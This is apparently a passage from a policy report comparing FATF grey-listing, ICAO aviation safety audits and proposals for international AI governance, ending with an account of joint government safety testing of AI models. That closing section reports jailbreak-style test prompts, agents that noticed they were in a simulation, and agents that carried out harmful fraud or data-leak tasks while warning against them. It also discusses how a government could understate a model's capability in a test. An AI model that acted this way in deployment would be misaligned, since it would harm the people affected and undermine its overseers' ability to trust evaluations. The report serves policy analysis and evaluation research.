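These percentages refer to GDP in a single quarter. A country that produces $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter, would lose about $760 million of inflows in each quarter affected. The estimate covers the three quarters before and the three quarters after the announcement. With only one quarter on either side, it falls to 4.8 per cent. Kida and Paetzold suggest that the shorter window may miss investors who react early or late, but that the longer one may include the effects of unrelated events. Grey-listed quarters made up only about 0.7 per cent of their data, so a few countries could strongly influence the result.

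In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) dispute the market explanation altogether. In later work they re-examined Morse's estimate that listing cut lending to a country's banks by around 15 per cent. Gaps in the economic data had reduced Morse's sample from 47 listed countries to 10. Removing the economic controls barely changed the result for those 10, so they left the controls out and restored the other countries. The estimated fall shrank to 2.3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no clear drop in foreign purchases of shares and bonds, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

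This result suggests that the earlier figure depended heavily on which countries had good data. It does not prove that listing is harmless, because the margin of error around the estimate for bank lending includes a fall of about 6 per cent, which would matter to a small economy.

Lagarda and Verastegui, in a working paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, find an effect in between. They used data as late as 2024 from 86 countries, 45 of which had been grey-listed at some point. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million in the example above. They also tested for a sudden break at publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Investors can often anticipate a listing, so a break on that date suggests that the listing itself matters as well as the problems behind it. Many banks update their automated risk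 systems only when FATF publishes its decision, which could explain the timing.

| Study | Inflow measured | Listed countries in the sample | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | Lending to banks | 10 | Fall of about 15 per cent |
| Kida and Paetzold | All capital | 28 | Fall of 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | Lending to banks | 47 | No clear effect |
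| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking and capital flows | 45 | Fall of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP |

The two estimates for lending to banks are percentages of that lending, so they cannot be compared directly with the estimates expressed as shares of GDP. Together, the studies make some loss of inflows likely, but 7.6 per cent of GDP looks too high for a typical country. Evidence from payment messages, summarised by Kida and Paetzold, also suggests a loss. Listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change consistently.

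Some of the loss also continues after FATF removes a country from the list. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost flows return, perhaps because banks that have closed a relationship are slow to rebuild it. If a country lost $200 million a quarter while listed, it would regain only $80 million to $140 million a quarter after removal. Countries therefore have a stronger reason to avoid the list than to get off it.

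Case-Ruchala and Nance suggest that banks might react less than governments expect because a list of countries adds little to the information banks already have. A bank has dozens of official lists to consult, some of which conflict, and it can buy detailed information about individual customers from specialist companies. Morse describes newer AI tools that could let a lender judge one Iraqi bank on its own record instead of treating all of Iraq as risky. If such tools spread, a listing would hurt fewer innocent customers but also put less pressure on their government.

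Even so, a government may change its laws because it believes that a listing will be expensive, whether or not it is. Case-Ruchala and Nance call this belief a "rational myth". According to *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a summary of research from La Trobe University in Australia, businesses and campaigners have used the threat of economic harm to push governments into complying, and governments have used it to weaken opposition to new laws. In the compliance inequality, the state acts on the loss it expects, so an exaggerated R can work as well as a real one. But this belief is a fragile basis for enforcement, because a finance ministry that reads the newer estimates might decide that being on the list is tolerable.

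### Côte d'Ivoire's two years on the list

FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on the grey list on 25 October 2024, after finding weaknesses in how the country detected and stopped illegal payments. The government agreed to an action plan covering bank supervision, criminal investigations, information sharing and enforcement. On 19 June 2026 FATF decided that the country had substantially completed the plan and approved an on-site check. The visit went well, and on 30 October its plenary removed Côte d'Ivoire from the list, along with Bulgaria, Monaco and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

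allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) describes what changed in those two years. The authorities supervised banks more closely, made it easier to find out who owns a company, and cooperated more with investigators abroad. Police made more use of financial intelligence, and the number of investigations and prosecutions rose. These changes go well beyond passing a statute, and the government made them quickly. They are still measures of effort, and a rise in prosecutions does not show that criminals are laundering less money.

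The reward for leaving the list is uncertain too. Foreign banks may now process Ivorian payments faster, but they will still make their own checks, and allAfrica warns that removal guarantees neither cheaper borrowing nor more investment.

Listing does not always get such a quick response. At the meeting that cleared Côte d'Ivoire, FATF expressed "significant concern" about Vietnam's slow progress. FATF again had to hint at something worse than the grey list, saying it would consider next steps unless it saw tangible improvements by February 2027.

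### Laws passed for show

A country can get off the list by meeting the criteria FATF assesses while doing little about crime. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, whose work Lagarda and Verastegui discuss, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance and damage their economies. Ma's study of labour rights found a similar gap between improvements in the law and in how workers were treated.

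FATF rates effectiveness separately from laws and gives it more weight in the current round. Evaluators visiting a country can also ask prosecutors how many cases have reached court. FATF is paying more attention to asset recovery, the seizure and return of criminals' money, and in 2024 it agreed how evaluators would judge countries against its tougher asset-recovery rules. Seized money is harder to fake than a new law, though the total also depends on how much criminal money there was to find.

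Nobody knows whether all this has reduced money laundering, because there are no good figures for how much takes place. The evidence on terrorism is slightly better. Morse reports that countries suffer fewer and less deadly attacks after adopting a comprehensive law on terrorist financing, but points out that a government worried enough to pass one is probably taking other precautions too.

Banks also may not follow the rules that governments write for them. Case-Ruchala and Nance cite experiments in which researchers wrote to banks as fictitious customers, with details that should have made the banks suspicious. Many banks were willing to serve them, and those in the leading financial powers were among the worst. This is a problem for FATF, because the governments of those countries generally have the laws it asks for. It also weakens the market explanation, since banks that overlook a suspicious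 customer may also overlook a listing.

### Poor countries and charities

Lagarda and Verastegui find that the fall in inflows is concentrated in emerging and developing economies, especially those open to trade and foreign capital. Many of them also have the least capacity to comply. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that evaluators had given the lowest rating to 84 per cent of the effectiveness outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. When nearly every country in a group fails, a lack of trained staff and money is a more likely cause than a lack of will. Chayes and Chayes would send help in such a case, whereas a listing may take away some of the money needed to fix the problem.

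The standards may also have little to do with a poor country's own priorities. Al-Jarani notes in *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford To) Win* that the rules on terrorist funding borrow heavily from laws written to fight drug cartels and organised crime. Morse gives the example of Fiji, which could reasonably ask why it needs an elaborate system if it has little financial crime. The counter-argument is that criminals look for places with the weakest rules, so a country with few launderers today might attract them if it were the only one without rules.

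Some of the harm reaches people who have no influence over their government. Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now often have one, which can charge more. For a time no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Morse thinks FATF did not foresee these effects in 2010, though she also blames other banking regulations for part of the decline in international banks. The penalty can also undermine the purpose of the rules, because when formal transfers become too slow or expensive, people may turn to informal dealers or cryptocurrency, which are harder for the authorities to monitor.

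FATF's main reply is its revised listing criteria, which it expects to halve the number of low-capacity countries listed in the current round. Of the four countries it removed in October 2026, Monaco would still get priority after another poor report because it is rich. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is one of the least developed countries, so FATF would have to agree that it posed a significant risk before giving it priority. At its October meeting, FATF's members also agreed to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

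The change seems fair, but it makes the list less informative. Two countries with equally bad ratings may now get different treatment because one has a larger financial sector. A bank that assumes a country is safe because it isn't on the list will sometimes be wrong, unless it also reads the evaluation reports.

A government can restrict the funding of charities that criticise it and say that it is fighting terrorism. *FATF Long Shadow* (2026), a study by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), collected civil society groups' experiences of "foreign agent" laws and cross-border repression in regions including the Western Balkans and Central Asia. Banks can also harm charities unintentionally, because an aid group that sends cash to a war zone looks risky to them.

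FATF responds that its rules should not disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or the money that migrants send home, and repeats this when it calls for extra checks on Myanmar. The advice is sensible but hard to enforce, because a bank can face a huge fine for letting a suspicious payment through and usually faces none for turning an honest charity away.

### Lobbying and powerful members

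Because the members make the decisions, a country has several chances to argue for leniency. It can dispute its ratings in the draft report, ask for more time under observation, and seek allies before the plenary meets. Kida and Paetzold describe listing as a case-by-case process that is "subject to debate and repeated extensions". Fixed rating thresholds limit bargaining, and Morse thinks banks trust the list largely because of this clear cut-off. But members still have to judge whether a country has made enough progress, and under the new criteria they must also judge whether a least developed country poses a significant risk.

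The other complaint is that FATF is hardest on the countries that matter least. Germany and Brazil, which were not on the list, took longer than some listed countries to adopt comprehensive laws on terrorist financing. Morse also points out that the United States holds criminal money from abroad because of its own laws on trusts and property. In RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), Tom Keatinge welcomes the attention to risk but wants higher standards for the financial centres that "continue to facilitate global illicit flows".

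FATF can reply that it has listed members before, including Greece and Turkey, and that its new criteria give members priority for review. *FATF NEWS* (2024), by the compliance consultancy Comsure, reports that members who qualify for listing will no longer get the year under observation. If FATF applies that rule, its members will face a stricter procedure than non-members.

In October 2026 FATF's plenary adopted new evaluations of the United States and Mexico, which FATF is due to publish in December. The US evaluation may test whether the process can put pressure on a powerful state. Even a harsh report might do the United States little harm, however, because hardly any international bank could give up dollars the way it can stop serving a small Caribbean island.

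## Aviation safety audits and the proposal to copy them for AI

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, audits how well each government supervises aviation and shares its findings with the other members. Those governments can refuse to let a country's airlines land, whereas each bank decides for itself how to treat a country on FATF's grey list. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a body like ICAO for AI. It would certify governments, and its members would restrict trade with any country that lacked a certificate.

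### Auditing the regulator

ICAO's audit programme, which began in 1999, checks whether a government can inspect airlines. To do this, a government must have suitable laws, employ qualified inspectors and act on what they find. ICAO does not inspect airlines itself, so a country with an excellent airline can still do badly if nobody in its government is competent to inspect it.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* divides safety oversight into eight "critical elements". The first five cover what a government has to set up, and the last three cover whether it uses what it has set up. The table gives average scores for 159 states.

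| Critical element | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Authorities with enough money and staff | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolution of safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

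The overall average rose from 62.5 to 68.7 per cent. The first five elements gained 9.6 points on average and the last three gained 3.7. Governments evidently found it easier to write rules and train staff than to make airlines correct their faults.

Auditors score a state using a standard list of "protocol questions", which numbered 790 in the 2020 edition. Each question tests one critical element in one of eight areas, such as pilot licensing, airworthiness or accident investigation. If the state cannot produce enough evidence, the answer counts as unsatisfactory. The score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers. Questions about aircraft design, for example, do not apply to a state that builds no aircraft.

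This score is easy to calculate but can mislead, because every question has the same weight. If 700 questions apply to a state, each failure lowers its score by about 0.14 points, whether the auditors found an outdated form or an airline that nobody had inspected. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety. It also issues a warning, called a "significant safety concern", when a state creates an immediate risk by letting an airline or another licence holder operate below minimum standards. ICAO stresses that this warning concerns the government's supervision and does not necessarily mean that a particular airline is unsafe.

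ICAO seems closer to an independent assessor than NATO or FATF. A state that ignores a request for information can receive an adverse finding, or even a safety concern, so it gains little by withholding evidence. But governments nominate many of the auditors, and ICAO postponed ten audits or other checks between 2022 and 2024 at states' request. ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* found that the regular budget provided nothing to maintain and develop the programme's essential software. Members could also weaken the audits by underfunding them, without disputing any findings.

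### From confidential results to a red flag

In the early years of its safety audits, ICAO gave the details of a state's failings mainly to that state. Assad Kotaite, the president of ICAO's council, had promised to make the results progressively more public, according to FlightGlobal's *Accident spate injects new urgency into body's efforts*. Then six major accidents in August and September 2005 killed more people than all the accidents of 2004. In March 2006 Kotaite told aviation chiefs from 153 states that weaknesses the audits had identified since 1999 remained, according to ICAO's *Directors General of Civil Aviation Conference on a Global Strategy* (2006).

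Six African states, Panama and Cuba objected to publishing the results. They were willing to share them with other governments but feared that making them public would hurt their airlines and tourism. FlightGlobal reports that, after a break for informal talks, Kotaite offered states two years to bring their systems up to standard before publication. He added that 24 states had already agreed to publish and that an ICAO official was waiting in his office for the others. Within half an hour, states that had just spoken against publication were supporting it, and many were appealing for help to pay for improvements. The World Bank and the European Commission then announced that they would help only states that agreed to publish.

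The threat of losing aid came after the reversal, so it cannot explain why the objectors first gave way, though it may have persuaded states that were still hesitating. ICAO also planned to name any state that had not agreed by March 2008. About 70 states had consented by the end of the conference, and around 100 had by the time Flight International reported on the plan later that year. By mid-2008 every member had agreed.

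However, each state could choose how much to publish. AeroSafety World (2008) found results online for 28 states, of which 14 had released the full report, averaging 152 pages. The other 14, including Thailand, had released only a one-page chart that scored each critical element from 1 to 10. Another 47 had chosen the chart in advance. Australia, Sweden and the United Kingdom also preferred the chart, although they had published full reports in the previous round, so the preference was not limited to weak regulators. This is consistent with the pattern Downs and colleagues describe, in which every state makes a promise once it becomes easy to keep.

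ICAO added a clearer signal in January 2014 when, according to its *Strategic Objective*, it began to publish unresolved safety concerns as a red flag on its website. Some years earlier, the United States had proposed that ICAO find a way to tell passengers about these concerns promptly.

### Landing rights as a penalty

ICAO cannot ground an airline, but its members can bar one from flying to their territory. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards and publishes the results. It can restrict or forbid flights by airlines from countries that it places in Category 2, the failing grade. The European Union publishes a list of airlines that may not fly there, and it can ban all of a country's airlines. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

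These are material sanctions, but governments can impose them without a collective vote. They also do fairly little harm to the government that imposes them, since most passengers can book with another airline. Brewster's objection to excluding members from a pooled agreement is therefore weaker here. A government could use a safety finding as an excuse to protect its own airlines from competition, but ICAO's published standards make such an excuse easier to challenge.

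A country whose airlines seldom fly abroad has less to lose from a red flag. In October 2017, five states still had one: Malawi, Kyrgyzstan, Haiti, Eritrea and Djibouti, according to The Thaiger's *International Aviation body removes red flag for Thailand*. None is a major aviation power. Most are also poor, so they may have lacked inspectors more than motivation. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, ICAO brought in experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to train Kyrgyz staff.

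### Thailand's two years under a red flag

ICAO audited Thailand's Department of Civil Aviation in January 2015. ch-aviation reported that Thailand met only 21 of 100 requirements. The most serious problems were in how the department awarded air operator certificates, the licences that airlines need to carry passengers.

On 20 March ICAO informed other governments of a significant safety concern, but did not yet tell the public. The Jakarta Post (2015) reported that within a week Japan had blocked new flights from Thailand and South Korea was considering similar measures. South Korea soon followed. Existing flights continued, so the restrictions mainly hurt new airlines with plans to expand. CAPA's *NokScoot and Thai AirAsia X set back by new ICAO-driven restrictions* notes that NokScoot, a long-haul budget carrier, had not yet begun its scheduled services. Japan and South Korea eased their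 measures in April, and Japan allowed some charter flights until the end of May.

Thailand then missed a deadline to fix the problems, and ICAO raised the public red flag on 18 June with 33 issues unresolved. Over the year Cambodia, Singapore, Australia and China also restricted some Thai carriers or checked them more strictly. Thai AirAsia X said it would suspend its route to Sapporo in Japan. Thai Airways, the national carrier, kept its regular flights but faced more frequent inspections. The FAA later moved Thailand to Category 2, which limited Thai airlines' flights to the United States, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Lifts Thailand's Safety 'Red Flag'* (2017).

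The government set up a command centre in September 2015 and replaced the department with a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), in October. British experts arrived the following April. CAAT's timeline (2017) shows that in September 2016 it began to recertify airlines that wanted to fly abroad. In June 2017 it asked ICAO to check its progress, and inspectors came that September. ICAO removed the flag in early October, about 27 months after raising it. By then 11 airlines had new certificates. Analysts at a Thai bank, SCB EIC, had warned in 2015 that restoring Thailand's safety credentials could take at least four years.

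Thailand made much deeper changes than a state would need to improve its image. But the case provides little evidence about the effect of reputation alone, because Japan restricted Thai airlines before the public knew about the safety concern, and most of the reforms came after both the public flag and months of restrictions by other countries. The missed deadline also supports Chayes and Chayes's point about capacity, since a government cannot train a corps of inspectors in three months, however much its airlines are losing. Japan also sent experts to help the regulator.

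### Audit scores and accidents

As evidence that the audits save lives, ICAO compares the actual number of fatal accidents with a projection that applies the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999 to later traffic. Actual accidents have fallen while the projection has risen. But the projection assumes that flying would not have become safer after 1999 without new efforts, and ICAO also credits better technology and other measures for the improvement. Trager and colleagues point out that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 even as passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, but most of that period came before the audits began.

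Neither comparison links a country's score to its accidents. A better test would be whether accident rates fell more in countries whose scores rose, after allowing for newer aircraft and growing wealth. That test would still be difficult, because fatal accidents are so rare that a small country with a poor regulator can go years without one.

Scores also rise and fall considerably between audits. Over ten years of repeat audits, ICAO recorded 50 rises averaging 20.8 points and 39 falls averaging 15.3. It treats the net gain of 4.9 points as a sign that the programme works, which may be right. But such large falls suggest that some regulators get worse between audits, or that scores depend partly on the auditors and the edition of the questions.

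### Certifying governments to regulate AI

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that, like ICAO, would assess governments and leave them to supervise companies. It would cover only civilian AI, which they define as all AI except systems built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence.

To earn a certificate, a government would have to write the agreed standards into law and show that it could enforce them. In one version of the plan, the government would have to require three kinds of licence.

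| Licence | Example of threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁴ operations in training | Advance notice of the data, training method and hardware; a risk evaluation; protection against copying |
| AI company | Training above a set amount of compute | Good security and a record of following the rules |
| Data centre | More than 1,000 specialised chips | No service to unlicensed companies; an account of all chips bought; reports on frontier training |

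A government with too few specialists to comply on its own could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

If a state had no certificate, members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included its AI, and could also stop selling it advanced chips and AI models. The plan's cleverest feature is that a state might have to impose these bans to keep its own certificate. Suppose a member loses 2 by imposing a ban, and each of ten members, including that one, gains 0.5. The group gains 5, but no member will act alone, because it would lose 2 and gain only 0.5. If its own certificate is worth 30 and depends on imposing the ban, it will impose it.

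The arrangement works only if members believe they would lose their certificates for failing to enforce the bans. Trager and colleagues accept that one important state's departure could lead others to leave, making enforcement voluntary again. They still prefer trade penalties, citing a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with trade or financial enforcement were the most likely to achieve their aims. That finding supports material sanctions, though states may also be more willing to attach penalties to promises they already expect to keep.

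### Standards, crashes and access to markets

Aviation began with much more agreement about the rules than AI has now. In 1944, fifty-two governments took about a month to negotiate the treaty that created ICAO, and ICAO's standards have accumulated ever since. In 2026, AI has national laws and company practices, but governments have not agreed on a comparable body of technical standards to apply everywhere. The proposal accounts for this by making agreement on minimum standards a condition of the plan. An assessor could already adapt some of ICAO's questions to ask whether a government has an AI law, employs qualified staff and can stop a dangerous project. It would be harder to judge whether those staff had tested a model well enough, because the tests are still developing.

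Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate in AI than in aviation, because the same AI model can serve both a bank and an army. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence because AI laws often exempt it and many of the rules that do apply are unpublished. A government could take a frontier project out of the proposed scheme by placing it under military control. Trager and colleagues reply that arms control is slow and should not hold up civilian rules, which could later serve as a model for the military. This is reasonable, but an assessor would still need to know when a government had moved a project to military control.

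Crashes are public, and they helped persuade states to publish their audits in 2006. AI failures sometimes become public, but many leave evidence only in a company's records. It can also be hard to tell whether the model, the company or the user was at fault. AI has no international system of accident investigation like aviation's, and even in aviation, investigation is the weakest of ICAO's eight audit areas, with an average score of 56 per cent. Without reliable counts of AI failures, it would be hard to show that certified states were safer.

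AI has only a partial equivalent of landing rights. An aircraft has to land where officials can stop it, whereas people can use a model over the internet or copy it. Advanced chips are easier to control, because they are physical goods and few companies can make them. A ban on chip exports could hurt a state that wants to train frontier models, unless it makes its own chips or already has enough. It would do less to stop a state from running a model it already has, since running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

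Import bans would be harder to enforce. A customs officer can see that a shipment contains chips, but not that a toy company used an uncertified country's model to design its product. Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods, and suggest that digital marks could help trace it, much as certificates trace timber from forest to shop. But timber only has to be followed from one buyer to the next, while an AI model might contribute to thousands of products and leave no obvious sign in any of them.

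The proposers also argue that the bans they propose would generally comply with international trade law, which allows restrictions for safety and essential security if they are not arbitrary. Agreed standards would make the bans easier to defend. But the proposers acknowledge debate over whether trade law applies to AI. A ban based on how a company designed a product is also easier to dispute than one based on a defect in the product.

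### Secrets and powerful states

Inspectors who learn how to test a frontier model may also learn how to build one. The plan therefore has governments inspect their own leading companies, while the international body checks the governments. This protects trade secrets but weakens verification, because foreign officials could not easily examine a model inside an American or Chinese laboratory, as they can a Thai aircraft that lands in their country.

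Secrecy would also make it harder to keep the standards up to date. If a new training method were ten times as efficient, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need only 10²³ and would fall below the licensing threshold. A government that knew about the method would have good reason to keep it from its rivals. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing the procedures that nuclear inspectors use to protect national intelligence, such as confidential briefings for a few trusted staff, but admit that these would not fully solve the problem. A state could also recommend a stricter threshold without explaining why, but other governments might suspect it was trying to hold back their companies.

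In aviation, the countries with the largest markets enforce the rules, and the countries they exclude are usually much smaller. The scheme would be most useful for AI if it could also restrain the countries that train the most capable models. But other countries would find those countries' technology and markets the hardest to give up, so Brewster's objection applies fully here. To address this, the proposers would give leading AI states more influence over the organisation, perhaps with reserved seats on its board like those for advanced nuclear states at the International Atomic Energy Agency. That might persuade them to join, but it would also give the states that most need independent assessment more control over the assessor.

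*International AI Institutions* warns that proposals modelled on bodies founded decades ago may underestimate how much world politics has changed. It notes that states now tend to adapt existing organisations and sign nonbinding agreements. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) similarly points out that ICAO began when binding treaties had better prospects, and recommends asking which functions AI governance needs instead of which institution to copy. Two of Trager's co-authors on the original proposal worked at Microsoft.

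The proposal partly anticipates this criticism, because the organisation would not need a treaty. It could be a private non-profit body, and members could put the trade bans in their own laws. Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start it and use access to their markets to attract others. The full proposal called for governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Britain held an AI safety summit in November 2023, but three years later the organisation does not exist. A small group could still start it without the United States or China, but it would have little control over the companies that build the most capable models.

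## Joint safety testing of AI by governments

Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify governments to regulate AI. No international body does this, but nine countries and the European Union already cooperate on testing advanced models through government bodies called AI safety institutes. Some of these no longer have "safety" in their names, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the national standards agency, NIST.

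The institutes test models and do not judge whether governments keep their promises. Anyone assessing a testing agreement would still need methods that produce much the same results whoever applies them, but results in the joint tests so far have often differed.

### From safety institutes to measurement science

The United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. China is not a member.

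In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing, which would help the public trust and adopt AI.

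The US government describes the network's purpose differently. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it will keep advocating for US interests. An institute with such instructions can still test models well, but the institutes are part of the member governments, so any assessment of those governments by the network would be peer review.

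In 2026 the network has mainly produced guidance. In February it listed points of agreement, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Under these, testers should state their aim in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report how uncertain the results are. In July the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests that software grades, often with another language model as the judge. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, the interpretation of results, and most of what is special about testing agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. A safety agreement would probably depend on these harder tests. According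 to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), more guidance will follow, with particular attention to agents.

### Three teams and one model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint test in October and November 2024. American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. They chose public tests that they knew were probably too easy for the model, because they wanted to study how to test together. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores.

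| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (% correct) | 96.2, corrected from 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, Singapore and the United States showed the model the same eight worked examples, but their first scores differed by 6.5 points. The teams compared code and transcripts and found two causes. They had used different software to extract the final answer from the model's text, and they had set different limits on how much it could write while reasoning. After they fixed both differences, the gap almost disappeared.

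The American and British scores for reading comprehension differed by more than 9 points because the teams prompted the model differently, not because of an error. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent time refining its instructions. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, and only Singapore included examples. Both scores are legitimate, but the American one shows roughly what the model can do with help, while the British one shows what it does with little help.

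### Disagreements over what counts as safe

Nine members, not including the United States, joined the second exercise in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore led tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts meant to make the models help with crime, breach privacy or copyright, or abandon their safeguards. A third model graded the answers, and people from the institutes then graded them too.

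The human graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. In six of the ten languages, the human and AI graders disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers, rising to 15 per cent in Telugu and 18.9 per cent in Japanese. They disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the human grader rejected it because it seemed to encourage the test.

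National law also complicated the grading. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to tempt the models into infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016. The prompt was therefore not a valid test under Canadian law, but it might still be one in a country with longer copyright terms, so two honest institutes could give the same answer opposite grades.

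### Agents and broken tests

The same nine members published a third exercise, on agents, in July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The two agents behaved safely in about 46 and 23 per cent of tasks on average. These rates are far below those in the previous exercise, but that exercise used different models and tasks.

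The grading was also less reliable. Two AI graders disagreed with human graders in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. People also disagreed with one another, and could not always settle whether a task was malicious or whether it was acceptable for an agent to send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some agents seemed to notice that they were in a simulation, and a few carried out harmful tasks while warning against doing so in the real world.

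UK AISI led a separate set of cybersecurity tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They tested two open models on puzzles in which an agent has to find hidden text by hacking. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. Faults like these can make a model look less capable of hacking than it is, which might falsely reassure a government.

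The published accounts conflict. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse when testers made its output more random, while Model F hardly changed. UK AISI's own summary reports that Model F did worse and Model E hardly changed.

The United States did not take part in this exercise either, although the testers used a version of the hacking puzzles that CAISI had written.

### What an assessor could judge

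If governments turned this cooperation into a pooled agreement to test frontier models together, an assessor could check whether each member took part, gave the others access to models, met an agreed test standard and published its results.

Participation is easy to record. Britain and Singapore are named as participants in all three exercises, and the United States only in the first. The United States did not breach a commitment by missing the other two, because the exercises were voluntary. Recording only whether a state took part would hide large differences in effort. In the third exercise, Singapore ran all the main tests of fraud and leaks, while Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks and helped with translation and grading. An assessor would have to say in advance how much work counts as taking part.

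Governments can more easily record whether testers had access to a model than promise that access. The joint exercises mostly used open models, which governments could test without persuading a company to hand them over. Testing matters most before a company releases a model, and pre-release tests have depended on separate arrangements. According to NIST, American and British testers examined OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024 and gave OpenAI their findings. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that UK AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies.

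*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI has such agreements with five developers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers can give the US government up to 30 days' access to models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. An assessor could count the days foreign testers had with each model, but could fairly blame the US government for a company's refusal only if the government had the power to make the company agree.

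### Why test standards and publication are hard to score

The 2024 scores show how much meeting a test standard can depend on the tester. With a pass mark of 90 per cent in mathematics, Llama would have failed Singapore's first test and passed the corrected one. With a pass mark of 80 per cent in reading, it would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore, although nobody had made a mistake.

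A high score on a safety test can show that a model is good at hacking or designing weapons, so a government that wanted to protect its leading company could give the model basic instructions, report a low score and declare the model safe. The network's guide would not clearly rule this out, because it requires the same scoring rules for every model but lets testers vary their instructions according to what they want to learn. An agreement would have to require testers to look for the model's best performance and specify roughly how hard they must try.

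Small tests add chance errors. If an agent passes 46 per cent of 156 tasks, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, even if everyone agrees on the grading. Such a result cannot show whether the agent meets a standard of 50 per cent.

An assessor would have to judge not only whether a government had published its results, but whether it had published enough. Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but do not say which model got which score. Readers can learn about testing from such a report, but they cannot tell which company has the weaker safeguards.

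Governments have good reasons to withhold some results. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a withheld result is dangerous or merely embarrassing, so the assessor would need to see the full results in confidence, as FATF's evaluators do with non-public documents.

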